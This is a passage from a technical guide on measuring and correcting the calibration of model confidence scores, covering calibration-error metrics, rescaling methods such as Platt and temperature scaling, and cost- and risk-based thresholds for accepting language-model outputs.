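Błasiok and Nakkiran use a calibration error called smooth ECE to set the bandwidth of their smoothed reliability diagram. To calculate it, the analyst applies the same kernel smoothing to the differences between confidence and outcome, then averages the absolute value of the resulting curve. Moving a score from 0.899 to 0.901 barely changes the result, whereas with ordinary bins the score could move into another bin.

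In the running example, it equals the ordinary ECE of 0.115. Neighbouring gaps would partly cancel if they had opposite signs and were closer together than the bandwidth. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) objects that the accompanying diagram omits sharpness, making it hard to compare two corrections that both calibrate well but separate answers differently.

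V-ECE avoids counting chance as miscalibration by splitting the data. The analyst fits a correction on four fifths of the answers and uses it on the remaining fifth only to decide whether each score is too high or too low. The analyst repeats this for each fifth, and the estimate is the average gap in the predicted direction. If noise makes the predicted direction wrong, the estimate falls, so on average it is a lower bound on the true error. In the tests on yes-or-no classifiers, the median estimate was 84% of the true value. The default version was more accurate than smooth ECE but statistically tied with the ECE from equal-count bins, which is much simpler to compute.

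Chatterjee and Barber's own measure, rankECE, sorts the answers by confidence and multiplies the errors of neighbouring answers:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (y_i − c_i)(y_{i+1} − c_{i+1})

Neighbouring predictions have almost the same score, so they should have the same calibration gap, and the product of their errors averages the square of that gap. If the system is calibrated, the errors are due only to chance and their products average zero. In tests on four models that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive, rankECE tracked the squared calibration error more closely than binned estimates, which depended heavily on the number of bins.

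### Calibration slope and intercept

A different approach is to fit a simple curve and report its parameters. The usual one is a straight line between log-odds, fitted by logistic regression:

log-odds of being correct = α + β × log-odds of the confidence score

A calibrated system has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. The intercept moves the whole curve up or down. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the middle. Virdee (2026), in *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers*, rescaled one classifier's scores by two methods and found slopes below 1 for both in all four test conditions.

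In the running example, the fitted slope is 0.65 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.80) and the intercept is −0.23 (−0.51 to 0.04). A confidence of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94, which the fitted line maps to 1.69, or a probability of 0.84. The observed accuracy at that confidence is 0.85, so the line fits well there.

The slope and intercept show the form of the error, which the ECE doesn't, but they capture only errors that follow a line. A system that is overconfident at 0.6, underconfident at 0.7 and overconfident again at 0.8 could have a slope close to 1 and an intercept close to 0.

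### Testing for perfect calibration

Even a calibrated system has a positive ECE, so a firm may want to know whether its result could be due to chance. A hypothesis test computes the p-value, which is how often results at least as extreme would occur if the system were perfectly calibrated.

Spiegelhalter's test does this with the Brier score. If the scores in the running example were calibrated, the expected Brier score would be the average of c(1 − c), which is 0.1265. The actual score is 0.2035. Under perfect calibration, the standard error of this difference would be 0.00635, so

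z = (0.2035 − 0.1265) / 0.00635 ≈ 12

A calibrated system would rarely give a value outside ±2, so chance can't explain the miscalibration.

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) lists the Hosmer–Lemeshow test as an alternative to the ECE. For each bin, the test squares the difference between the actual and expected number of correct answers and divides by the variance expected from chance. It then adds up the results. The total for the running example is 152, while a calibrated system would exceed about 11 only 5% of the time. Lane cites an experiment on a deliberately miscalibrated classifier in which this test gave stronger evidence of miscalibration than Spiegelhalter's.

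Tests with a fixed number of bins can miss errors that alternate within a bin, even with unlimited data. *T-Cal* (2022) addresses this by using more bins as the sample grows. In its simulations, tests based on slope and intercept had the same weakness as fixed bins. Chatterjee and Barber have since turned rankECE into a test that uses no bins and is much faster than earlier kernel-based tests. One version detects miscalibration about as well as the best of those earlier tests.

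Small calibration errors take many answers to detect. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, tests based on the ECE needed more than 10,000 answers to detect an error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 answers they reliably detected only errors above 10%. The firm needs fewer answers if it tests only whether mean confidence exceeds accuracy. If the true gap is 0.02 at every score and scores are distributed as in the running example, about 2,500 answers would give it an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

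A p-value doesn't show whether an error is large enough to matter. A test on 100 answers may miss a serious error, while a test on a million will detect a tiny one in almost any real system. An interval is more useful because it shows how large the error might be. In the running example, the interval for the overall gap is 0.115 ± 0.027, or about 0.09 to 0.14. For other measures, the firm can find the interval by bootstrapping. It draws 1,000 answers at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, recomputes the measure, and does this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

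Bootstrap confidence intervals work poorly when the ECE is close to 0. Each resample adds its own chance error, and none can have a negative ECE, so the interval tends to be too high and may exclude 0 even for a calibrated system. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) offers a method for the squared ECE and applies it to language models' verbalized confidence.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

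ECE remains the default metric. Chiron and colleagues still called it standard in 2026, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* describes it as the one scientific papers usually report. Its faults are also widely known. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends proper scoring rules and reliability diagrams instead, because ECE depends on arbitrary bins and doesn't distinguish a good model from a constant forecast.

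Some papers criticise the ECE and report it anyway. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a way of calibrating groups of models, warns of the ECE's "severe limitations" but treats very high values as a sign of trouble. In its results, the method that came second overall on the other measures was one of the worst by ECE.

There is less agreement on a replacement. CalArena stated in May 2026 that no estimator of calibration error was "widely recognized as satisfactory". It used the Brier score to rank methods for rescaling scores and kept a 15-bin ECE only as a diagnostic, because the ECE favours methods that themselves use bins. Proper scores such as the Brier score also have critics. Lane cites medical researchers who prefer the ECE because they think the Brier score doesn't reflect a model's clinical value.

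Much of this disagreement comes from using one number for different purposes. The Brier score is a sensible way to choose between two versions of a system tested on the same questions, since it rewards both calibration and discrimination. But it doesn't show whether answers given 0.95 confidence are right 95% of the time, and a fixed threshold depends on that. To find out, a firm needs to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy at the scores it will act on. The newer estimators add little when a system uses only a few distinct scores.

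### A minimum report

Anyone deciding how far to rely on a system's scores needs at least a reliability diagram with counts, a proper score, a calibration measure with an interval, and a measure of discrimination. For the running example, the report would contain the following.

| Item | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagram | Five points below the diagonal, based on 100, 100, 150, 250 and 400 answers | Shown for each point |
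| Brier score | 0.2035, compared with 0.2059 for a constant 0.71 | Difference: −0.011 to 0.006 |
| ECE, one bin per score | 0.115, all from overconfidence | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.64 to 0.71 |

The firm should report the Brier score alongside that of the constant forecast, because the Brier score depends heavily on the success rate. A score of 0.2035 is slightly better than the base rate here but would be very poor for a system that is right 95% of the time. The firm should also describe the bins used to calculate the ECE. The intervals assume that the 1,000 answers are independent, so if customers asked some questions many times, the firm should resample whole questions rather than single answers.

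## Rescaling the scores

The scores in the running example are too high, but higher scores still go with higher accuracy. A firm can correct such scores without retraining the system by passing each one through a function that returns a better calibrated score. Researchers call this post-hoc calibration.

The firm freezes the model, the prompt and the scoring method. It then fits the rescaling function on its calibration set and measures the result on fresh test data. In use, the firm applies the same function to every new score, so the trust model stays static.

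Rescaling the scores after training also affects which version of a model to freeze. Developers often stop training when the loss on held-out data is lowest, but rescaling can remove much of the calibration error later. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) therefore proposes keeping the version whose loss is lowest after a quick rescaling. In its experiments, this gave a lower final loss on several kinds of data and model.

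### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

John Platt introduced one of the most common maps in 1999 for support vector machines. These classifiers place each input on one side of a boundary and give it a score s, which can be any number. Platt scaling turns that score into a probability:

q = sigmoid(a·s + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The slope a makes the scores more or less extreme, and the intercept b moves them all up or down. If the system already gives probabilities, the natural choice for s is their log-odds. Then a and b are the calibration slope and intercept from the previous section.

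Some software, including the Python library scikit-learn, uses the probability itself as s. Then no values of a and b leave every score unchanged, so the map distorts scores that were already right. Berta and colleagues found that, on 13 two-class image-classification tasks, the log-odds version improved the Brier score by 0.034 on average, compared with 0.011 for the probability version.

Temperature scaling has only one parameter. It divides all of a classifier's logits by the same positive number T, the temperature:

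p = softmax(z/T)

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. For the customer message with logits 3, 1 and 0, the system's confidence in "delivery" was 0.844. With T = 2, the logits become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.63. Dividing every logit by the same positive number can't change which is largest, so the system still picks "delivery" and its accuracy stays the same.

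When there are more than two classes, however, rescaling can change the order in which different messages rank. Suppose one message has the logits 1, 0 and −10, and another has 1.8, 0 and 0. Their confidence scores are 0.73 and 0.75. With T = 2, the scores become 0.62 and 0.55, so the first message now ranks higher.

With two classes this can't happen, and temperature scaling is the same as Platt scaling on log-odds with b = 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* points out. Guo and colleagues made the method popular for neural networks in 2017, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a test of calibration that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

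### The running example on log-odds

Each answer in the running example is either correct or wrong, so the firm can apply both maps to the log-odds of the score. A score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by T = 2 gives 1.47, which corresponds to a probability of 0.81.

| Original score | Log-odds | With T = 2 | With slope 0.63, intercept −0.13 | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
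| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With T = 2, the ECE falls from 0.115 to about 0.026. Most of the remaining error comes from the top score, which is now slightly too low. The map with a slope and an intercept lowers the ECE to about 0.014. These parameter values are illustrative. They suit the same 1,000 answers used to evaluate them, so a real test would need separate data.

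Either map lowers the Brier score from 0.2035 to 0.190, close to the 0.189 that perfect correction of the five scores would give. The AUROC stays at 0.67 because neither map changes the order of the answers.

No corrected score reaches the old threshold of 0.9, so keeping it would send every draft to an employee. A threshold of 0.8 on the new scale would select the same 400 answers as before, but the firm would now know that about 15% of them are wrong.

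### Choosing the parameters

People usually choose the parameters that give the lowest log loss on the calibration set. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so with enough data it favours the map whose probabilities are closest to the true ones. For temperature scaling, a computer finds the best value in a fraction of a second, and Mattei and Loureiro show that there is only one such value as long as the calibration set contains at least one wrong answer.

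At the temperature T that minimizes log loss, the actual log loss equals the loss expected if the rescaled probabilities were true. An overconfident system has a higher actual loss than its probabilities imply, and raising T closes the gap. In the running example, this temperature is about 1.83. Choosing T so that mean confidence equals accuracy gives about 1.96 instead. Both values leave an ECE close to 0.025, so the choice between them hardly matters here.

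Temperature scaling can use log loss to repair a model that was itself trained on log loss, because it adjusts only one parameter and uses new examples, whereas training adjusts a huge number of parameters to examples the model has seen many times. Mattei and Loureiro add that overfitting may not fully explain overconfidence, since in some theoretical models calibration does not simply get worse as the number of parameters grows.

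Language models also have a temperature setting that uses the same formula, but users set it by hand to make the text more or less varied. It rescales the probabilities of the possible next tokens before the model picks one at random, so it changes what the model writes. A calibration temperature is fitted to labelled data and changes only the confidence score of a finished answer.

Raising the sampling temperature doesn't reliably make text more varied. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model in which raising it makes the whole text slightly more predictable over part of the temperature range. Changing the temperature can also interfere with calibration. If a firm measures confidence by agreement among repeated answers, a new temperature changes the scores, and the firm has to refit its calibration map.

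### Beta calibration

On log-odds, Platt scaling stretches or squeezes high and low scores by the same factor. Beta calibration allows a different factor at each end:

q = sigmoid(a·log p − b·log(1 − p) + c)

If a = b, beta calibration reduces to Platt scaling. The extra parameter helps when a system is overconfident in only one direction. Suppose operators approve 1% of the actions that T-Tech's critic scores at 0.01, but only 91% of those it scores at 0.99. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, beta calibration lowers 0.99 to 0.91 and leaves 0.01 almost unchanged. A single temperature that lowered 0.99 to 0.91 would also raise 0.01 to 0.09.

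Quadratic scaling, a more recent method, adds a squared log-odds term to Platt's formula. It also has three parameters and can bend the curve in a similar way.

### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Unlike the maps so far, histogram binning does not assume that the correction has a particular shape. The firm divides the scores into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the share of answers in that bin that were correct. In the running example, with one bin per score, 0.95 becomes 0.85 and 0.85 becomes 0.70.

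This can correct an error of any shape, even when a system is less accurate at 1.00 than at 0.95. But it also makes all the scores within a bin equal. With three bins of roughly equal size, the scores 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 would all become 0.56, and the firm could no longer tell these answers apart by score.

Isotonic regression, described in the section on reliability diagrams, sets the bins from the data and never reverses the order of two scores. It still produces ties, and it can return exactly 0 or 1 at the ends of the range. In the example with eight answers, it gave the two highest scores a probability of 1 based on one correct answer each. If a later answer with either score is wrong, the log loss is infinite.

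On 832 two-class problems with tabular data, Berta and colleagues found that isotonic regression improved the Brier score slightly, by 0.002 on average, but raised the log loss by 0.16. A variant called centred isotonic regression joins the middles of the bins with straight lines, which removes most ties. It did better on the Brier score but had the same problem with log loss.

### Vector and matrix scaling

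A single temperature treats all classes alike. If a classifier is too ready to label messages as refund requests, the firm may want to lower that class's logit and leave the others alone. Vector scaling does this by giving each class k its own slope and intercept:

p = softmax(a_k·z_k + b_k)

Matrix scaling goes further and lets every class's new logit depend on all the old ones:

p = softmax(Wz + b)

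Here W is a K × K matrix, where K is the number of classes. Matrix scaling can correct confusion between particular pairs of classes, for example if a high logit for "account" usually means that the logit for "refund" is too low.

Both methods can change the system's answer. Suppose a message has logits of 1.0 for "delivery" and 1.2 for "refund". If vector scaling subtracts 0.5 from "refund", that logit falls to 0.7 and the system answers "delivery" instead. Such changes may raise or lower accuracy, so the firm has to measure it again. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear map of this kind that never changes the top answer.

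The larger danger is the number of parameters in matrix scaling, which grows from 12 for three classes to 10,100 for 100 classes. In 2017, Guo and colleagues tried matrix scaling on an image classifier with 100 classes, using a calibration set of 5,000 images, and it raised the ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 1.3%, as did vector scaling, which had found nearly the same correction for every class. Histogram binning lowered it to 2.7% and isotonic regression to 5.0%.

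Those results made temperature scaling the default for several years. They came from 19 combinations of model and dataset, evaluated mainly with a 15-bin ECE, and later work has revised the conclusions drawn from them.

### What CalArena found

The CalArena benchmark, from May 2026, is the largest comparison so far. Berta and colleagues describe it as nearly 2,000 experiments, and their list adds up to 1,791. Each experiment pairs a trained classifier with a dataset and applies up to 19 maps to the same predictions. Forty-one of the experiments use images, and the rest use tables of data.

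The main measure is the improvement in Brier score on test data. A map can't add information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from better calibration. The Brier score also penalizes a map that loses information, for instance by creating ties, while the ECE does not. In the running example, the improvement with T = 2 would be 0.2035 − 0.190, or about 0.013.

On two-class problems, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration did best on average. All three are smooth maps based on log-odds. A fourth method, which fits a spline (a flexible smooth curve), came close behind. The gains were small on tables of data. For older types of model, the best map improved the Brier score by 0.004 on average, with an uncertainty of the same size, and no map consistently beat leaving the scores unchanged. The gains on images were about ten times as large.

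For problems with more classes, structured matrix scaling ranked first. It uses the same formula as matrix scaling but penalises large corrections, and the penalty is heavier when there are many classes and few examples. The next table gives averages for 20 experiments on image classifiers.

| Map | Improvement in Brier score | Improvement in ECE | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
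| Structured matrix scaling | 0.052 | 0.089 | +0.8 |
| Vector scaling | 0.048 | 0.085 | +0.6 |
| Isotonic regression, class by class | 0.042 | 0.073 | +0.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Histogram binning, equal counts | −0.051 | 0.067 | −10.9 |
| Matrix scaling without penalties | −0.101 | −0.042 | −4.4 |

Equal-count histogram binning scored well on ECE, but it made the predictions much worse and lowered accuracy by 11 points. Binning methods also ranked below the uncorrected scores in many of the experiments on tabular data. Plain matrix scaling failed, as it did in the 2017 result, but the structured version succeeded, which shows that the problem was fitting so many parameters without constraining them.

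The ranking of the methods depends on the number of classes. With three classes, fitting a separate spline for each class did slightly better than structured matrix scaling. With 1,000 classes, structured matrix scaling would need about a million parameters and was too slow to run. Ensemble temperature scaling, which averages the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled ones and a uniform guess, did best there.

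CalArena evaluates the whole list of class probabilities, so the maps might rank differently for a firm that needs only the top answer's confidence. The researchers also ran every map with fixed settings, and some might improve with tuning. Most importantly for anyone using a chatbot or an agent, the benchmark contains no language models.

### Rescaling a language model's confidence

For language models, the firm can treat each answer as right or wrong and rescale its confidence score with one of the two-class maps. The firm first has to cap verbalized confidence, at 99.5% for example, because a stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds. It also has to keep the cap as part of the map.

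Wang and colleagues tested four such maps in a social-science study where language models rated texts on a scale from 0 to 100. A rating counted as correct if it was close enough to the human one, for example within 10 points. They fitted each map on 1,000 labelled texts per dataset. The results below are for GPT-5-mini's verbalized confidence, averaged over nine datasets.

| Map | ECE | Brier score |
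|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.485 |
| Platt scaling | 0.031 | 0.157 |
| Beta calibration | 0.023 | 0.160 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.026 | 0.162 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.256 | 0.249 |

Across the models, Platt scaling and beta calibration usually cut the ECE most, but they also move the scores closer to the overall success rate. Wang and colleagues call this "resolution collapse" and conclude that temperature scaling is better because it preserves the ranking of the answers.

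That conclusion does not follow, because Platt scaling with a positive slope also preserves the ranking of the answers. For a single score per answer, both maps therefore leave the AUROC unchanged. A negative slope would reverse the order, and a slope of zero would make all the scores equal. Isotonic regression does create ties, but its results in the table are close to those of the two smooth maps.

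Platt scaling and beta calibration also had better Brier scores than temperature scaling, which did badly because it has no intercept and so cannot move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. If a model's confidence is 90% but its accuracy is 20%, even an infinite temperature lowers the confidence only to 0.5, while Platt scaling can lower it to 0.2. In 15 of the study's 16 combinations of model and score, temperature scaling ended with a Brier score between 0.247 and 0.258, close to the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 gets whatever the accuracy.

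Rescaling does squeeze the scores together, but only because the original scores carried little information. Suppose answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right 22% of the time, and those with 60% are right 18% of the time. The calibrated scores are then 0.22 and 0.18. The wide gap between the original scores had hidden how poorly they separated right answers from wrong ones. A firm in this position needs a different confidence score.

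Wang and colleagues propose training a small model on the language model's ratings and confidence. For GPT-5-nano, this lowered the average ECE from 0.403 to 0.228 and the Brier score from 0.376 to 0.248. Platt scaling did better on the same scores, with an ECE of 0.023 and a Brier score of 0.161, but it requires human ratings for training, which the small model does not.

### Calibration without labels

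*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also works without labels. It relies on the finding that base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, are often better calibrated than the finished versions. On questions with a fixed set of options, it chooses the temperature that brings the finished model's probabilities closest to those of its base model.

Difficulty arises when the two models choose different options, because forcing the finished model to match a base model that disagrees with it pushes the temperature too high. An earlier method dropped these questions, which can discard a large share of the data. The typical rate of disagreement was 29% on a set of medical questions and 47% on a set of mathematics questions.

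SupportCal keeps the questions on which the finished model and its base model disagree, but gives them less weight. Suppose the finished model chooses A, while its base model gives 0.4 to B and 0.3 to A. The base model's support for A is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If a few other base models give A an average support of 0.6 by the same calculation, the question gets a weight of 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. Questions on which the model and its base agree have a weight of 1.

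| Questions | Finished models tested | Uncorrected ECE | Dropping disagreements | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (MedMCQA) | 12 | 31.9% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Mathematics (MathQA) | 7 | 26.4% | 7.8% | 5.7% |

Most of the gain comes from using the base model, and the weights add a smaller but consistent improvement. On a third task, judging the sentiment of tweets, the ECE stayed at about 15% even with SupportCal. Another label-free method, which averages a model's answers over different orders of the options, did better for several models, including three of the seven on mathematics.

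The method also fails completely if, on balance, the base model gives lower probabilities to the options the finished model rates higher. The best temperature is then infinite, which makes every option equally likely. Luo and colleagues compared SupportCal only with other methods that need no labels, so their results don't show how much accuracy a firm loses by not using labels. The method requires access to the base model, which rules out most rented models, and it does not yet handle free-text answers.

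### How rescaling goes wrong

The most common mistake is to test a map on the data used to fit it. If the firm fits histogram binning to the 1,000 answers in the running example and measures the ECE on the same answers, it gets exactly 0. But each bin's success rate is an estimate, so the corrected scores would on average be about 0.024 away from the true rates, which is no better than the error left by a single temperature. Fitting the map to the model's training data is worse still. Platt did this, and compensated by softening the labels from 1 and 0 to slightly less extreme values.

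A small calibration set causes a different problem because it may contain no errors. A system that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making none in 20 cases. Without errors, the log loss keeps falling as the temperature T approaches 0, and temperature scaling turns every confidence score into 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either adding a small penalty or forbidding temperatures below 1, so that rescaling can never increase confidence.

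Even with some errors in the set, the estimates can be too rough to use. In the running example, the 95% interval for the slope was 0.50 to 0.80 with 1,000 answers. With 100 similar answers it would be roughly 0.2 to 1.1, so the firm couldn't be sure the scores needed correcting at all.

Venn–Abers prediction, one of the methods in CalArena, shows this uncertainty. It fits isotonic regression twice for every new answer, once counting that answer as correct and once as wrong. If the two resulting probabilities are far apart, the calibration set holds little evidence about scores like that answer's. When used to correct scores, however, the method barely improved the Brier score on tabular data.

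Ties matter when the firm has to choose which answers to check. If isotonic regression gives 300 answers the same score and employees have time to check only 100, the corrected scores can't determine which 100. The firm can keep the original scores to break these ties, but that doesn't help when the original scores are tied too. In the running example, 400 answers share the score 0.95, and no function of that score can separate the 60 wrong ones from the rest.

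Improving a confidence score also does not correct a wrong answer. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether one thing directly causes another, such as whether exposure to a virus directly causes a positive test. When the influence was only indirect, the models still said yes in 40% of cases. Their confidence, based on the logits for "yes" and "no", was often close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong.

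When the researchers raised the temperature on the saved logits, calibration improved for Gemma-4-31B and changed less for Qwen2.5-72B. The AUROC hardly changed for either, and every wrong "yes" remained a "yes". Similarly, after any rescaling that keeps the answers the same, 290 of the 1,000 answers for the firm's customers are still wrong. A rescaling map is also fitted to the cases in its calibration set, so it can stop working when the cases change.

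### Choosing a map

Platt scaling on log-odds is a sensible first choice for a score that estimates how likely one answer is to be correct. It has only two parameters, it was among the best maps in CalArena, and its intercept lets it correct the scores of language models that are wrong more often than right. The firm can try beta calibration or quadratic scaling if the reliability diagram shows different errors at high and low scores and there are enough labelled answers to confirm the pattern. Temperature scaling suits a small calibration set if accuracy is above 50% at every score above 0.5.

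A firm that needs probabilities for all the classes can start with temperature scaling, which never changes the predicted class, and move to structured matrix scaling if it has enough data. With around 1,000 classes, ensemble temperature scaling is better. Histogram binning and ordinary isotonic regression make sense only when the calibration set is large and no smooth curve fits the error.

Whichever map the firm picks, it should test the original and corrected scores on fresh data, and keep the original scores unless the corrected ones have a lower Brier score.

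## Deciding when to accept an output

If the scores are calibrated, a firm knows that about 15% of the answers scored 0.85 are wrong. Whether it should send those answers unchecked depends on how much a wrong answer costs compared with a check.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong answer that reaches a customer costs the firm L, and a human check costs R and catches every error. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, sending it unchecked costs (1 − p)L on average, while checking it costs R. Sending it is cheaper when (1 − p)L is less than R, which gives

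p > 1 − R/L

With L = 100 and R = 20, the threshold is 0.80. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the firm's original threshold of 0.9 would be right if a wrong answer cost ten times as much as a check. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces rules of this kind to Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best trade-off between making errors and rejecting cases.

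Here are the costs of four policies for the 1,000 answers in the running example.

| Policy | Sent unchecked | Errors sent | Cost of errors | Cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Raw scores, threshold 0.80 | 650 | 135 | 13,500 | 7,000 | 20,500 |
| Scores rescaled with T = 2, threshold 0.80 | 400 | 60 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Send everything | 1,000 | 290 | 29,000 | 0 | 29,000 |

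Using the raw scores would cost the firm more than ignoring them and checking every answer. The firm would also underestimate its costs, because the raw scores imply only about 58 errors and a total cost of 12,750. The problem is the 250 answers scored 0.85. Since 30% of them are wrong, each costs 30 on average if the firm sends it and 20 if an employee checks it. Rescaling lowers their score to 0.70, so they go to an employee.

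The saving of 2,000 compared with checking everything is uncertain. The top 400 answers were 85% accurate, and the 95% interval around that figure puts the saving between 600 and 3,400. The top score, 0.81, is also only just above the threshold. With a temperature of 2.2 it would have been 0.79, and every answer would have gone to an employee. The map with a slope and an intercept gives these answers 0.85, a wider margin above the threshold.

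### When checks miss errors

Employees don't catch everything. Suppose they find and correct a share d of the wrong answers they check. A checked answer then costs R plus (1 − p)(1 − d)L for the errors that slip through, and sending it unchecked is cheaper when

p > 1 − R/(dL)

Less reliable checks therefore lower the threshold, because the firm gets less for its 20.

| Errors caught | Threshold | Check everything | Best use of the scores |
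|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 20,000 | 18,000 (send 400) |
| 80% | 0.75 | 25,800 | 22,600 (send 400) |
| 60% | 0.67 | 31,600 | 26,700 (send 650) |

If employees catch only 60% of errors, checking everything costs more than checking nothing, which costs 29,000. The firm can estimate this rate, d, by mixing known wrong answers into the ones employees check.

A check can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Polat and colleagues derived a formula that includes this for their database check of chemical claims. If e is the error rate before the check, the rate afterwards is

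e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)fb

Here d is the share of errors the check detects, r the share of detected errors it repairs, f the share of correct answers it flags by mistake, and b the share of those wrongly flagged answers that the correction spoils. For molecular formulas, e was 0.22, d was 0.82 and r was 0.97. Without the last term, the formula predicts an error rate of 4.5%, close to the observed 4%. Across kinds of claim, 80% to 97% of detected errors were repaired, but the program detected between 19% and 94% of errors. The same arithmetic applies when an employee does the checking instead of a program.

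### Selective prediction and the risk–coverage curve

Often nobody can say what a wrong answer costs, but the firm can still look at how many errors it would send at each threshold. Researchers call this setting selective prediction, in which a system answers some questions and abstains on the rest or passes them to someone else. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the two standard measures. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those questions, which here is the error rate. The risk–coverage curve plots one against the other at every threshold.

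| Lowest score accepted | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 60 | 15.0% |
| 0.85 | 65% | 135 | 20.8% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 195 | 24.4% |
| 0.65 | 90% | 240 | 26.7% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 290 | 29.0% |

A firm with time for 350 checks can see from the curve that the risk for the answers it sends is 20.8%. If the score couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones, the curve would be a flat line at 29%. Rescaling the scores without changing the order of the answers leaves the curve the same and only changes which threshold goes with each point.

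The curve allows comparisons between scores that use different scales. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), Qwen-7B answered science questions from the ARC-Challenge set. When it checked its own answers, the error rate at 80% coverage was 27.1%, compared with 36.9% for a score based on average token likelihood. The difference was much larger when errors were limited to 10%, where the self-check allowed the model to answer 46.3% of the questions and the likelihood score only 0.9%. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the self-check did worse than the summed token likelihood.

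A model trained to abstain has no threshold to adjust, so it gives only one error rate, at one share of questions answered. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends setting the competing method's threshold so that both answer the same share of questions, then comparing their error rates. Otherwise a model can look more accurate just because it answers fewer questions.

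### A threshold with a guarantee

The 15% risk at the 0.95 threshold is an estimate from 400 answers, and the true rate may be higher. If the firm tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best, it is likely to pick one whose measured risk is low partly by chance. Methods for selective risk control add a safety margin. Dong and Shinnou (2026) describe a simple method of this kind in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*.

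1. Set a target for the error rate among accepted answers, say 20%, and an acceptable chance of missing it, say 5%.
2. List the candidate thresholds before looking at which answers were right.
3. At each threshold, count the accepted answers in the calibration set and the errors among them.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on each error rate. With five candidates, use 99% bounds, so that the chance of any of them being too low is at most 5%.
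5. Of the thresholds whose bound meets the target, choose the one that accepts the most answers. If none does, the scores can't support the target with the data available.

In the running example, 60 errors in 400 answers give an exact binomial upper bound of 19.6% on the error rate, so the 0.95 threshold passes. At 0.85, the observed error rate of 20.8% is already too high. A simpler formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln 100/800), or 7.6 percentage points, to the observed 15%, giving a bound of 22.6%. With that bound, the 0.95 threshold would also have failed, leaving the firm with nothing to send.

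The guarantee is that at most 5% of calibration sets would lead the firm to a threshold with a true error rate above 20%. This holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, though poor scores reduce coverage. But it requires the calibration and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and could have arrived in any order. If customers start asking about a new product, the guarantee no longer holds.

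Meeting an error target also doesn't necessarily minimise cost. The 0.85 threshold, with a bound of 24.7%, would meet a target of 25%, but the firm would then send the 250 answers that are cheaper to check than to send unchecked. This can happen because the guarantee limits the average error rate among accepted answers, so very good answers can make up for bad ones, whereas the cost rule is applied to each score separately.

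Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven open-weight models, with 100 random splits of the data for each. Qwen2.5-14B got 8.8% of trivia questions wrong. With a 5% target, the exact bound let the model answer 62% of the questions, and 4.0% of those answers were wrong. Hoeffding's bound gave no acceptable threshold in any of the 100 splits. For Vicuna-13B on common-sense questions, even the exact bound gave none in 86 splits, and in the other 14 the error rate averaged 5.5%, above the target. This can happen because the guarantee limits how often the procedure returns a bad threshold across all runs, including those that return none. If it rarely returns a threshold, most of the ones it does return can be bad. Dong and Shinnou also tried every observed score as a threshold without the correction in step 4, a procedure the proof does not cover.

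Conformal methods reach related guarantees by another route. In their original form, they return a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A later version, conformal risk control, limits the average of any loss that can only grow as the system accepts more. The share of all messages that receive a wrong, unchecked reply is such a loss. If a threshold lets through k errors in n calibration cases, it passes when

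(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target

For a target of 10%, the 0.95 threshold passes with 61/1,001, or 6.1%, and the 0.85 threshold fails with 13.6%. The 6.1% is lower than the 15% in the table only because it counts all the messages, including the 600 that went to employees.

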